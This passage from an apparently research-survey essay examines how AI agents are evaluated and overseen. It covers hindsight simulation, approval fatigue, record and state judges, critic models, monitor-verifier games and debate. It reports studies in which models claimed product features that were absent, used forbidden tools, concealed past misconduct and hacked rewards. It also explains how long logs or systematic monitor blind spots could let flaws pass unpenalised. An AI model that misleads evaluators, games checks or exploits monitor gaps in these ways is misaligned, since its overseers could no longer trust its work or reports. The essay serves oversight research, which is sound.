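A 2025 analysis by the agency's inspector general, which Oil & Gas Watch reported, found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 4% when some daily monitors went offline and by 9% at sites that sample every third day. The figure for daily monitors seems to conflict with Zou's result, but outages, unlike scheduled days off, may have causes that also affect the air. The inspector general did not find evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site.

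These studies are an imperfect guide to AI training. Indonesian officials hired relatives because they wanted to help them, whereas training doesn't reward a system for private benefits that the evaluator can't see. Displacement in AI systems should therefore come mainly from competition for effort, as with the builder. On the other hand, officials make such choices only occasionally, and habit, law and the opinion of neighbours restrain them. Training tries a huge number of variations and reinforces whatever scores better, so it can pick up savings in effort too small for any official to bother with. The Environmental Protection Agency avoids random monitoring days because of their administrative cost, but developers can check episodes at random cheaply, which leaves the agent no schedule to learn. Random timing doesn't help, though, with consequences that no check would record.

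The field evidence suggests that displacement usually limits richer observation as a remedy without making it useless. The remedy fails when a new channel draws effort away from something both unobserved and essential, as the bonus for speed did. In other cases, developers have to weigh the gains against losses elsewhere that the routine channels don't record. Olken could judge the audits only because he had core samples that the auditors didn't collect. A developer who adds a channel needs a similar check, such as an occasional expensive inspection of whatever the routine channels leave out.

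### Waiting for consequences, or simulating them

Supporters of richer observation make a strong point that evaluators can delay judgment until late effects appear. But ratings that take a year to collect may apply to a model that its developer replaced months ago, and collecting them means letting real people act on bad advice.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding early signs of success instead can go badly wrong. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the reward function gives even a small reward for an intermediate step, the agent earns more on average by staying at that step, so it never moves on to the goal.

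Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user would do after a conversation and what would follow, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the simulation. The method addresses evaluators' mispredictions of the future, since an AI system can gain by making those predictions too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues distinguish this from the problem that Lang and colleagues study.

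They tested the method mainly on shopping assistants. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant which of three options has it. The true return is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product without the feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. With simulated customers, one small model trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true return fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. The same model trained with hindsight had a lower average rating of 0.41 but a true return of 0.18.

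Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, who each dealt with an assistant trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Training method | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating (out of 5) | True return | Regret |
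|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so people who judged only the conversation could not reliably tell the honest assistant from the misleading one. This is good evidence that hindsight can remove an incentive to mislead, at least for small models and purchases whose outcome is easy to state.

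Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches the ideal as the evaluator sees further ahead. If the evaluator sees N steps and rewards range from 0 to 1, the unseen steps can distort a comparison by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ), where γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. After 50 steps, this limit is about 0.05 when γ is 0.9, but about 60 out of a possible total of 100 when γ is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the people who need it most, those who care about the distant future.

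A simulator will make mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that these do little harm because they don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by misleading the user. When they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own, much smaller model, the true return in the simulated tests fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

However, this argument covers persuasion, not the choice of what to recommend. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand of dishwasher never breaks down. An assistant that always recommends this brand earns excellent hindsight ratings without making a false statement, and training will favour this behaviour. Such errors could not matter much in the shopping tests, where success depended on a short table of features and prices, but no such table exists for how a pension fund will perform over the next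 thirty years.

Hindsight can also leave out what would have happened if the user had chosen differently. In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant trained with hindsight recommends one at $950 as the only suitable option, although another at $770 also has adjustable racks. The customer buys the more expensive one, finds that the racks adjust and has no reason to complain. The training method had shown evaluators only how the chosen product turned out. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals the full set of outcome information. It brought ratings and true return closer together, but it requires a simulator that can supply the outcomes of options the customer didn't choose.

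When an evaluator can't see the mistake in the flawed proof, hindsight helps only if the mistake eventually causes something the evaluator can recognise, such as a crash in a program that relied on the theorem.

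## Evaluators cannot use everything they are shown

Even evaluators who could recognise every flaw may not have time to look for them all. An agent may leave a log of several thousand lines, and nobody may read the line that reveals its mistake, even if that line is accurate and easy to understand. Evaluators can therefore take in much less evidence than they are given.

In Lang and colleagues' model, the difference between what evaluators are shown and what they use appears in the evaluator's belief. Suppose two observations are identical except for one line of a log, and the evaluator skips that line. The evaluator then believes the same thing in both cases, so both observations have the same apparent return and the line has no effect on training.

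### Twenty checks

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent finishes a job and hands over one record for each action it took. The evaluator has time to check 20 records, chosen at random, and notices a flaw in a checked record with probability 0.8. A flaw gains the agent 1, perhaps because it saves effort, and costs the agent 10 if the evaluator catches it. With N records, the expected penalty for a flaw is

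10 × 0.8 × 20/N = 160/N.

| Records | Chance that the evaluator catches the flaw | Expected penalty | Does the flaw pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 4.0 | No |
| 100 | 16% | 1.6 | No |
| 200 | 8% | 0.8 | Yes |
| 400 | 4% | 0.4 | Yes |

Training discourages the flaw when there are 40 records but encourages it when there are 400, with the switch at 160. This happens even though the evaluator is just as careful with 400 records and has ten times as much evidence available.

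The dilution depends on each flaw appearing in only one record. If the developer records the same job in ten times as much detail, a flaw may leave traces in ten records instead of one. The evaluator would then catch it about a third of the time, and the expected penalty would be above 3. More detail about the same events is therefore less of a problem than records of more events, where any one record could contain the only evidence of a flaw.

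The reward model scores every job, but it doesn't make up the shortfall because it reproduces the evaluators' mistakes. In the case with 400 records, it would still take off only 0.4 for a flaw on average. It would help if evaluators marked the exact record in which they found a flaw, because the developer could then train a detector on the checked records alone and run it on all 400.

### Ignoring the surplus

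A defender of richer observation could reply that an evaluator who could cope with 40 records can keep checking those and ignore the other 360. This is the reasoning behind Blackwell's theorem, and it is correct as far as it goes. Using all 20 checks on the original 40 records keeps the expected penalty there at 4, which is better than spreading the checks so thinly that they deter nothing.

But the expected penalty in the other 360 records is then zero. If the agent can do its harm in an action that only those records cover, it gains 1 and the harm goes unseen. Ignoring the surplus stops the new records from making things worse, but it also gives up the benefit the developer wanted from them. It can even do harm if other people assume that a complete log means somebody has checked it.

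### Checking at random, and checking where it matters

Unlike the published schedule in Zou's study, random checks give the agent no pattern to exploit, but they still cover only a small share of the records. With 400 records, the developer needs either more than 50 checks or a penalty above 25.

Raising the penalty takes none of the evaluator's time, but it increases the losses from false alarms. Suppose evaluators wrongly find fault with 1% of the sound records they check. With 20 checks, an agent whose work is flawless loses 2 on average when the penalty is 10, and 5 when it is 25. An agent with flawed work loses almost as much to false alarms, so the higher penalty doesn't favour flawed work over honest work, but it can make doing nothing more attractive than either.

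Risk-weighted checking works better than evenly spread checking when the evaluator knows where serious harm can occur. Suppose that 40 of the 400 records cover actions such as deleting files or sending data out, where a flaw gains the agent 1, and that a flaw in any other record gains it 0.1. Six checks among the 40 risky records give an expected penalty of 1.2 for a flaw there, and five among the other 360 give 0.11. Both penalties exceed the gains, so these eleven checks deter both kinds of flaw, while twenty evenly spread checks would not deter the serious kind.

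The weights have to be right, though, because an agent that can do serious harm through an action the evaluator classes as harmless faces a penalty of only 0.11. Developers should therefore base the classes on facts the agent can't control, such as which files an action could reach, not on the agent's own description of the action. They also need to keep some checks in every class, partly to find misclassified actions.

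*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing a sample of the work at AI companies whose research now relies heavily on AI-written code. Independent auditors would select an important experiment or change and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI system. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This tests whether anyone has understood the evidence, which an ordinary audit of documents doesn't. Sampling keeps the cost down, and the prospect of an audit might make people read everything more carefully, though the scheme is so far only a proposal.

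### What people check when they oversee software agents

The illustration assumes that evaluators check carefully until their time runs out. In practice, they may look at everything but stop paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests.

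In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are safe and people should approve them. A blog post by Hyrax describes a test, done at Anthropic's request, in which testers faced 1,053 commands known to be dangerous. They blocked 143 (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

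In the illustration, a person who blocks 17% of dangerous commands imposes an expected penalty of 1.7, enough to deter a flaw worth 1. If the person blocks only 5%, the expected penalty falls to 0.5, which is too low. The person still sees every command, so fatigue alone accounts for the drop. The test warrants some caution because Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests with its classifier, and the details are second-hand.

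Hyrax also cites a report that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that users read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. That is plausible, but users may also reject plans more often because plans need changes more often than commands do.

Interviews support the idea that people concentrate on plans. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used software agents at work. Few watched an agent while it ran, and those who did mostly skimmed its log or written reasoning. When they reviewed finished work, many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When the code used a library or language they didn't know, some simply trusted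 the agent.

The developers had sensible reasons. They hadn't written the code, so they took longer to understand it, and after each correction they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. How carefully they checked also depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line because colleagues would base decisions on the code, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

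These shortcuts save time, but they shift the evaluator's attention to evidence the agent can influence. The agent helps write the plan, usually writes the summary and often writes the tests. If a developer logs every action but reads only the summary, the logs don't inform the evaluation.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the participants rarely watched their agents work partly because they gave them fairly small tasks. Agents have since taken on longer jobs, so the pressure to skim has probably grown. Bodkin and colleagues report that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has increased while reviewers write fewer comments per line. Comments measure attention only roughly, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add, but the decline fits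 what developers describe. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse with time, because people who hand over their work lose practice at it and so lose the skill to notice when an agent goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train new models on the judgments of tired or deskilled users, the models learn from approvals that nobody thought about. The paper makes this loop credible but does not measure it, since it is a position paper that draws largely on older research into automation.

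The overload in all of these cases was accidental. Claude Code asked for permission so often because Anthropic designed it to, and the developers had more code to read because agents write quickly. None of these findings is evidence that an agent had learned to tire people out.

### A judge that reads the record, the state or both

AI judges don't tire as people do and can read far more, so a developer might give a judge every source of evidence and expect it to use them all. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tested this expectation in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, using language models that had to decide whether an agent had done harm.

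One study compared three judges that used the same underlying model and definition of harm. The first read the record of the agent's actions, including its final message. The second didn't see the record but could use read-only tools to inspect the state of the computer, such as its files, browser data and screens. The third had both the record and the tools.

The episodes came from three collections. OS-Harm has 150 episodes in which an agent operates a desktop computer, and people labelled each one safe or unsafe. The other two collections have 45 file-system episodes and 75 browser episodes. In these, Setia and colleagues often varied how the agent did a given kind of harm, for example by having it copy stolen data to a different folder.

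The record judge and the state judge both gave verdicts on 127 harmful episodes across the three collections. Both caught the harm in 66 episodes, only the state judge caught it in 33, only the record judge caught it in 10, and neither caught it in 18.

Some harms look innocent in the record. In one browser episode, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy, but the record showed only that the agent had saved a card. Other harms leave the state unchanged, as can happen when an agent goes along with a malicious instruction hidden in a document.

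Setia and colleagues recommend keeping the two judges separate and treating an episode as harmful if either of them does. The table compares this rule with each judge alone. The total for the judge with both sources is the sum of the paper's results for the three collections. It covers 126 harms because that judge gave no verdict on one harm.

| | Harms caught | Share | False alarms on 86 harmless OS-Harm episodes |
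|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 76 of 127 | 60% | 6 |
| State only | 99 of 127 | 78% | 14 |
| One judge with both sources | 102 of 126 | 81% | 14 |
| Two separate verdicts combined | 109 of 127 | 86% | 15 |

The combined rule catches the most harm, but it more than doubles the record judge's false alarms and costs about 1.7 times as much as a single judge with both sources.

The judge with both sources investigated less than the state judge, although both had the same budget. On the 150 OS-Harm episodes, it used its tools an average of 12.6 times per episode, compared with 24.1 for the state judge. Counting only the uses that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge stops investigating once it has an account of what happened. The developers who read a plan instead of the code did something similar.

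It is less clear how much this reduced effort hurt the judge's performance. According to the abstract, the judge with both sources missed more harms than the state judge did, but the detailed results show this only for the browser episodes, where it missed two and the state judge missed one. It missed fewer than the state judge on OS-Harm (19 against 22) and on the file-system episodes (3 against 5, with one abstention). A judge can also use an account of events to decide where to look, which would save effort without any loss.

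A single judge with both sources can find harms that combining two separate judges' verdicts would miss, because some harms become clear only when the evidence is considered together. In one file-system episode, the agent had deleted documents. The state judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, and the record judge didn't consider the episode harmful, but the judge with both sources caught the harm.

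In a small experiment on the wording of the record, the agent ran the same harmful command each time, but in some versions its instructions began with a statement that everything was fully authorised. The record judge caught four of six harms without this statement and one of six with it. The state judge caught all six either way. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance.

The samples are small. Setia and colleagues ran each file-system and browser variant once, used one agent per collection and didn't repeat the judging to check that verdicts were stable. The record judge also had to decide in a single pass without tools, so part of the state judge's advantage may come simply from being able to investigate. The advantage disappeared on OS-Harm, the only collection that the researchers didn't vary themselves, where the record judge caught 67% of harms and the state judge 64%. But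 people had labelled those episodes from the record, which may have favoured the record judge. All three authors work at Truth Audit Labs, an Indian AI assurance organisation that may benefit from demand for tools like this one.

Even so, the separate verdicts can help evaluators who are short of time. On OS-Harm, the two judges agreed on 84% of episodes. Accepting every combined verdict gave an error rate of 20%, but accepting verdicts only where the judges agreed reduced it to 15%. A person could then focus on the remaining 16% of episodes. AI-written critiques are similarly meant to direct an evaluator's attention, down to particular lines.

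The agents in these episodes hadn't trained against any of the judges, so the harms the judges missed show what a judge can overlook even when no agent has learned to avoid its attention.

### When training rewards what evaluators overlook

An agent whose reward depends on a busy evaluator has an incentive to make checking harder. In the illustration, a flaw in a job with 100 records has an expected penalty of 1.6, which is more than the agent gains from it. If the agent splits its actions into smaller steps and produces 200 records, the expected penalty falls to 0.8, and the agent benefits from the flaw as long as producing the extra records lowers its reward by less than 0.2. The agent doesn't need to understand why this works, because longer logs would go along with higher scores and training would reinforce them.

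A long log doesn't prove that an agent is hiding flaws, because an agent may also write one to show that it did good work, as in overjustification. To tell the two apart, developers could check whether flaws are more common in jobs with long logs than in jobs of similar difficulty with short ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on training and limited attention, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with about seven billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, on two tasks and measured how well people could judge the results. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than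 most people can read closely in that time. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on general human preferences and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they based the reward only on whether a program passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated how their evaluators checked code. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

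| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, although the models had barely become more accurate. In one of the reading conditions, evaluators did worse than chance. They worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after training. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests for them.

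After training, the reading models argued for wrong answers more consistently and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one such case, the new program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the original program had passed 58%.

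The harder code in Wen and colleagues' study was probably a by-product of training for easy tests, rather than a learned way to overload evaluators. Nobody read the programs during training, and the reward depended only on two tests, so training could not favour confusing code for its effect on readers. Training directly rewarded passing the kind of simple test that a hurried evaluator writes. The confusing style then happened to make people's checking worse.

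The reading results are in more serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a large part of the findings. During training, the model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, which usually weren't enough to answer the question, and the reward model received none of the story. Neither could distinguish a true argument from a false one, so the model could increase its reward only by making its arguments sound right.

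Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for the version with general preferences. Accuracy then rose with the reward, and they found no evidence for the original claim. They also had to switch to a newer model that could read longer texts, and they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. The original team has replied that it deliberately left the story out because real evaluators have no time to check a long text.

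The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Its reward model is closer to an evaluator who takes in only the argument, and the correction gave both the model and the reward model the full text. That supports richer observation, with the important condition that the reward model could read what it was given, which a person with three minutes could not have done.

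To find out whether agents learn to overload evaluators, researchers would need to let an agent choose how much it records and reward it based on the verdicts of evaluators with fixed reading time. If the agent learned to overload them, its logs would grow during training while its work got worse, and the logs would stop growing once evaluators had time to read everything.

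## AI-written critique as an added channel

An evaluator who can't read a log of several thousand lines can have an AI system read it and report anything that looks wrong. Unlike a camera or a log, this critique interprets the evidence and identifies where the evaluator should look. It may add no facts beyond those in the log, but it saves the evaluator's attention because confirming an error on a given line is usually easier than finding it.

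In the illustration with twenty checks, randomly checking the 400 records gave a flaw an expected penalty of 0.4, less than its gain of 1. Suppose a critic reads all 400 records and flags the flawed one 70% of the time, and the evaluator still recognises a flaw in a checked record with probability 0.8. If the critic flags no more than 20 records, the evaluator can check them all, and the expected penalty is 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6, regardless of the log's length. If the critic flags F records, and F is more than 20, the expected penalty drops to 112/F. A critic that flags more than 112 records per job therefore makes the flaw profitable again.

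A critic may raise false alarms because of how it was trained, as well as from lack of skill. If developers reward it for critiques that evaluators find convincing, it can gain by inventing convincing faults. Unlike a camera, the critic then has its own incentive to manage appearances.

### From self-critique to CriticGPT

To test the basic idea, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the passage describes the narrator's adventures with a quiet king, and the summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game.

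People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When human writers had made a summary deliberately misleading, people with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came directly from the model, which supplied about as many as unassisted people found in total. This suggests that assisted people found only about half as many flaws by themselves as unassisted people did, so they seem to have searched less.

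Saunders and colleagues trained the critic to imitate critiques that people had written, so it was not rewarded for persuading anyone. They also trained one model to both summarise and critique, reasoning that the critic should then be able to detect any mistake the summariser could. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that the models' ability to state a flaw was catching up with their ability to recognise that an answer had one. A model may therefore detect that an answer is flawed without being able to describe the flaw to the evaluator.

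OpenAI later used RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and that it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

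The critic sometimes invented bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, which is a good reason to keep a person between the critique and the reward. The 63% preference figure is weaker evidence than the number of real bugs found, because it measures how good the critiques looked to the people comparing them.

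### An agent, a monitor and a verifier

A critique removes the incentive to deceive only if finding real deception rewards the critic and penalizes the agent. Li and colleagues build both conditions into a game in which the penalty has to exceed the error advantage of deception.

The monitor, which reads the full record, either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none. The verifier, which stays fixed throughout training, then scores this report. A perfect verifier would give these scores, where c is any positive number:

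| Monitor's report | Record contains deception | Record contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation that the record supports | +c | – |
| Accusation that the record does not support | −c | −c |
| No deception found | −c | 0 |

The monitor's payoff is this score. The agent's payoff is

apparent return − λ × score,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Taken literally, the formula pays the agent when the monitor makes a false accusation, because subtracting a negative score adds to the payoff. In their experiments, Li and colleagues avoid this by counting negative scores as zero for the agent.

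The goal is an equilibrium in which the monitor gives its best report on every possible record, including records the agent doesn't currently produce, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. Such an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many possible actions, states and critiques.

With a perfect verifier, the monitor scores highest only when its reports are accurate, so in equilibrium it exposes every deception. A policy that deceives in every episode therefore loses λ × c on average, and one that deceives in half of them loses half as much. As long as this loss exceeds the policy's error advantage, the policy can't be part of an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that at least one of the truly best policies is honest, so it doesn't cover cases where the best result depends on hiding something, as with the assistant that deleted incompatible versions from a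 list.

The theorem guarantees an honest agent, but not the best one. Honest policies receive no penalty, so the agent still picks the one among them with the highest apparent return. In the NumPy example, an agent with a distrustful evaluator produced a long log to prove that it had done the job. The log hides nothing, so a truthful monitor cannot accuse the agent of anything, and training still selects the long log over the better quiet installation. The game therefore removes deceptive inflation but can leave overjustification in place. A critic that also pointed out good work the evaluator had missed might correct this, but the monitor in this game is not rewarded for doing so.

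### When the verifier makes mistakes

Real verifiers make mistakes, so let ε be the largest amount by which the verifier's average score for any report on any record differs from the perfect score. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is still the best strategy under two conditions.

The first is that ε is less than c/2. On any record, a perfect verifier scores a truthful report at least c above a false one. Errors can lower the truthful report's score by up to ε and raise the false report's by up to ε, so the margin is at least c − 2ε. As long as this margin is positive, the monitor still does best by telling the truth.

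The second is that the penalty exceeds the gain from deception, even after allowing for the verifier's errors. These errors are scoring true accusations too low and penalising honest work.

In the earlier example, honest work was worth 10 but looked like 8, and the fake was worth 3 but looked like 9, which gave the fake an error advantage of 8. Suppose c = 1 and every run of the fake involves deception. At worst, the fake's average score is 1 − ε and honest work's is ε, so their penalties differ by λ × (1 − 2ε). The theorem requires this difference to exceed 8. For this fake, a difference above 1 would be enough, because it looks only 1 better than honest work.

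| Largest verifier error (ε) | λ that meets the theorem's condition | λ that deters this fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 8 | above 1 |
| 0.1 | above 10 | above 1.25 |
| 0.2 | above 13.3 | above 1.7 |
| 0.4 | above 40 | above 5 |
| 0.5 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A developer could set λ very high to be safe, but the verifier's errors would then penalize honest agents heavily. With ε = 0.4 and λ above 40, an honest agent could lose 16 on average, twice the apparent return of its work. The agent would stay honest, but its choice among honest policies could depend more on which ones the verifier wrongly flags than on which ones do the job well.

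### Training small models against a monitor

Li and colleagues tested the game on three small agents, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The monitor had to quote the behaviour it objected to and the evidence against it, then explain in one sentence how the two conflicted. A program checked that the quotations appeared in the record, and the verifier, a copy of Qwen3-8B, then judged whether the evidence supported the accusation. The researchers updated the monitor more often than the agent so that it could adapt to the agent's new tricks.

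The agents worked in three settings:

- In role-playing, the agent had a private work log that described its own past misconduct, such as leaving backdoors in a client's code. The client then asked what had gone wrong.
- In a search task, the agent answered factual questions and had access to a tool that returned the correct answer. The documentation said that the agent was not authorised to use it.
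- In a shopping task, the agent chose from about 1.18 million products and had access to two forbidden tools that made the choice easier.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led all three agents to use the forbidden search tool in at least 99.7% of episodes. In the shopping task, they made about one forbidden call per episode. The effect on role-playing was less uniform. Qwen3-8B's deception rate fell from 69.0% to 30.9%, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that reinforcement learning drove deception to nearly 100% in every task.

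The researchers compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, a mixture of task and safety training, a fixed monitor that gave only a verdict, an agent trained to monitor its own reasoning, and an untrained version of their own monitor. The table gives the best result without the trained monitor, then the result with it. Success in the search and shopping tasks counts only if the agent didn't use a forbidden tool.

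| Agent | Role-playing: deception rate | Search: success | Shopping: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.4% → 6.3% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4% → 9.4% | 27.6% → 46.8% | 15.6% → 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% → 7.2% | 37.6% → 47.4% | 80.5% → 85.9% |

The average gains are 26.0 percentage points in role-playing, 15.3 in search and 39.8 in shopping. The smaller agents account for most of the shopping gain. Qwen3-8B gained 5.4 points in shopping, which is less than the margin of error on either figure, so its gain may be due to chance.

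Training the monitor mattered a great deal. With the untrained monitor, Qwen3-8B's deception rate in role-playing reached 96.6%, higher than before any training. Under the fixed monitor that gave only verdicts, deception first declined, then rose sharply. One would expect this if an agent eventually finds something an unchanging critic misses, and training then reinforces it.

A weaker monitor also worked. With a three-billion-parameter model monitoring Qwen3-8B, the deception rate was 5.6%, and success was 47.8% in search and 85.2% in shopping. The weaker monitor caught less at first and usually needed more updates. This result is encouraging for overseeing systems more capable than their critics, but the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, the same model as the agent.

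The theorem doesn't certify these agents, because it requires the verifier's error to stay under 0.5c for every record and every critique, and the reported errors are averages. Li and colleagues report 0.176c for Qwen3-8B and 0.485c for a Gemma-3-4B verifier, both under the limit. Each figure is 2c times the share of valid accusations that the verifier rejected. A verifier that always rejected one kind of valid accusation would have an error of 2c in those cases, four times the limit, even if they were rare in the test.

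The verifier's quality affected the outcome. When the researchers removed the program that checked quotations, the verifier approved about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent used the forbidden search tool in nearly every episode.

### A truthful record

The game assumes that the monitor reads a truthful record of everything the agent did. Finding a quotation in the record doesn't prove that the event it describes happened. If an agent can alter its logs or cause harm where nothing is recorded, even a perfect verifier will accept the monitor's report of no deception. Critique therefore needs the same protections against tampering as other channels. A full record may also include the agent's written reasoning, which developers have good reason to keep from graders.

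The experiments gave the monitor unusually good records. The role-playing work log included an explicit account of the misconduct, and the tool documentation listed the forbidden tools, so the monitor mostly had to compare what the agent did or said with another part of the same text. Judging whether an unusual repair to a program was sensible would be much harder.

The role-playing setting is still good evidence that critique can direct an evaluator's attention to facts it already has. The reward model there received the complete record, including the private work log, and often rewarded misleading answers anyway. The monitor added an accusation that tied facts already in that record to the agent's answer.

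### Blind spots that agent and critic share

A critic built from the same model as the agent has roughly the same knowledge, which is why Saunders and colleagues trained them together. For the same reason, it probably misses many of the flaws the agent would miss. If such a flaw saves effort, training will favour it whether or not the agent detects it.

The pattern of a critic's errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a critic misses 10% of flaws, each flaw adds 1 to the agent's reward, and each confirmed accusation subtracts 10. If the misses are random, every kind of flaw has an expected penalty of 9, and none is worthwhile. If the missed 10% are all the flaws of one kind, that kind has no expected penalty, and training will push the agent towards it. The critic's accuracy is the same in both cases before training, but in the second it falls as the agent produces more of the flaws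 the critic misses.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that monitors with systematic errors did worse during training than simulated monitors of similar or lower accuracy whose errors were random. Their agent had only four billion parameters, but the reason for the difference doesn't depend on model size. Developers would probably gain more from adding a second critic with different weaknesses than from adding a slightly more accurate copy of the first.

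Retraining the monitor, as Li and colleagues do, can remove a blind spot only if the monitor sometimes makes the right accusation by chance and the verifier marks it as correct. Otherwise, training has no correct accusation to reinforce.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A critic can also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. This problem came up in research on debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Researchers hope the debaters can reduce a large disagreement to a small one. Suppose one system writes a complicated change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects to one function, then to one call that function makes to a software library, and finally to a claim about which version of the library is installed. The judge can check that claim without understanding the program.

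A dishonest debater can hide a false step by splitting an easy question into many hard ones. The opponent may be sure that at least one step is false but be unable to say which, and so lose the debate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unintentionally in earlier debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues propose different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

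Suppose an argument has ten steps, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Under the old rules, the critic has to name the false step, so it succeeds one time in ten. Under the new rules, the estimator gives each step a 90% probability of being true. The prover could insist that 90% is too low for step four, but it gains nothing on average unless it knows more about that step than the estimator does. The argument needs all ten steps, so it fails.

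Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with not much more computation than its opponent. An honest prover can also always win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the individual claims don't much change the probability of the conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem in an earlier version.

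The drawback of the stability condition is that it treats a correct proof with ten uncertain but essential steps the same as the flawed ten-step argument, because the rules can't distinguish them. The paper accepts this as an error on the side of safety. Training would then push the prover towards arguments with some redundancy, such as a program with several tests that each support its correctness. This is mostly good, but an agent might also choose a worse solution because it is easier to defend, which is another case of overjustification.

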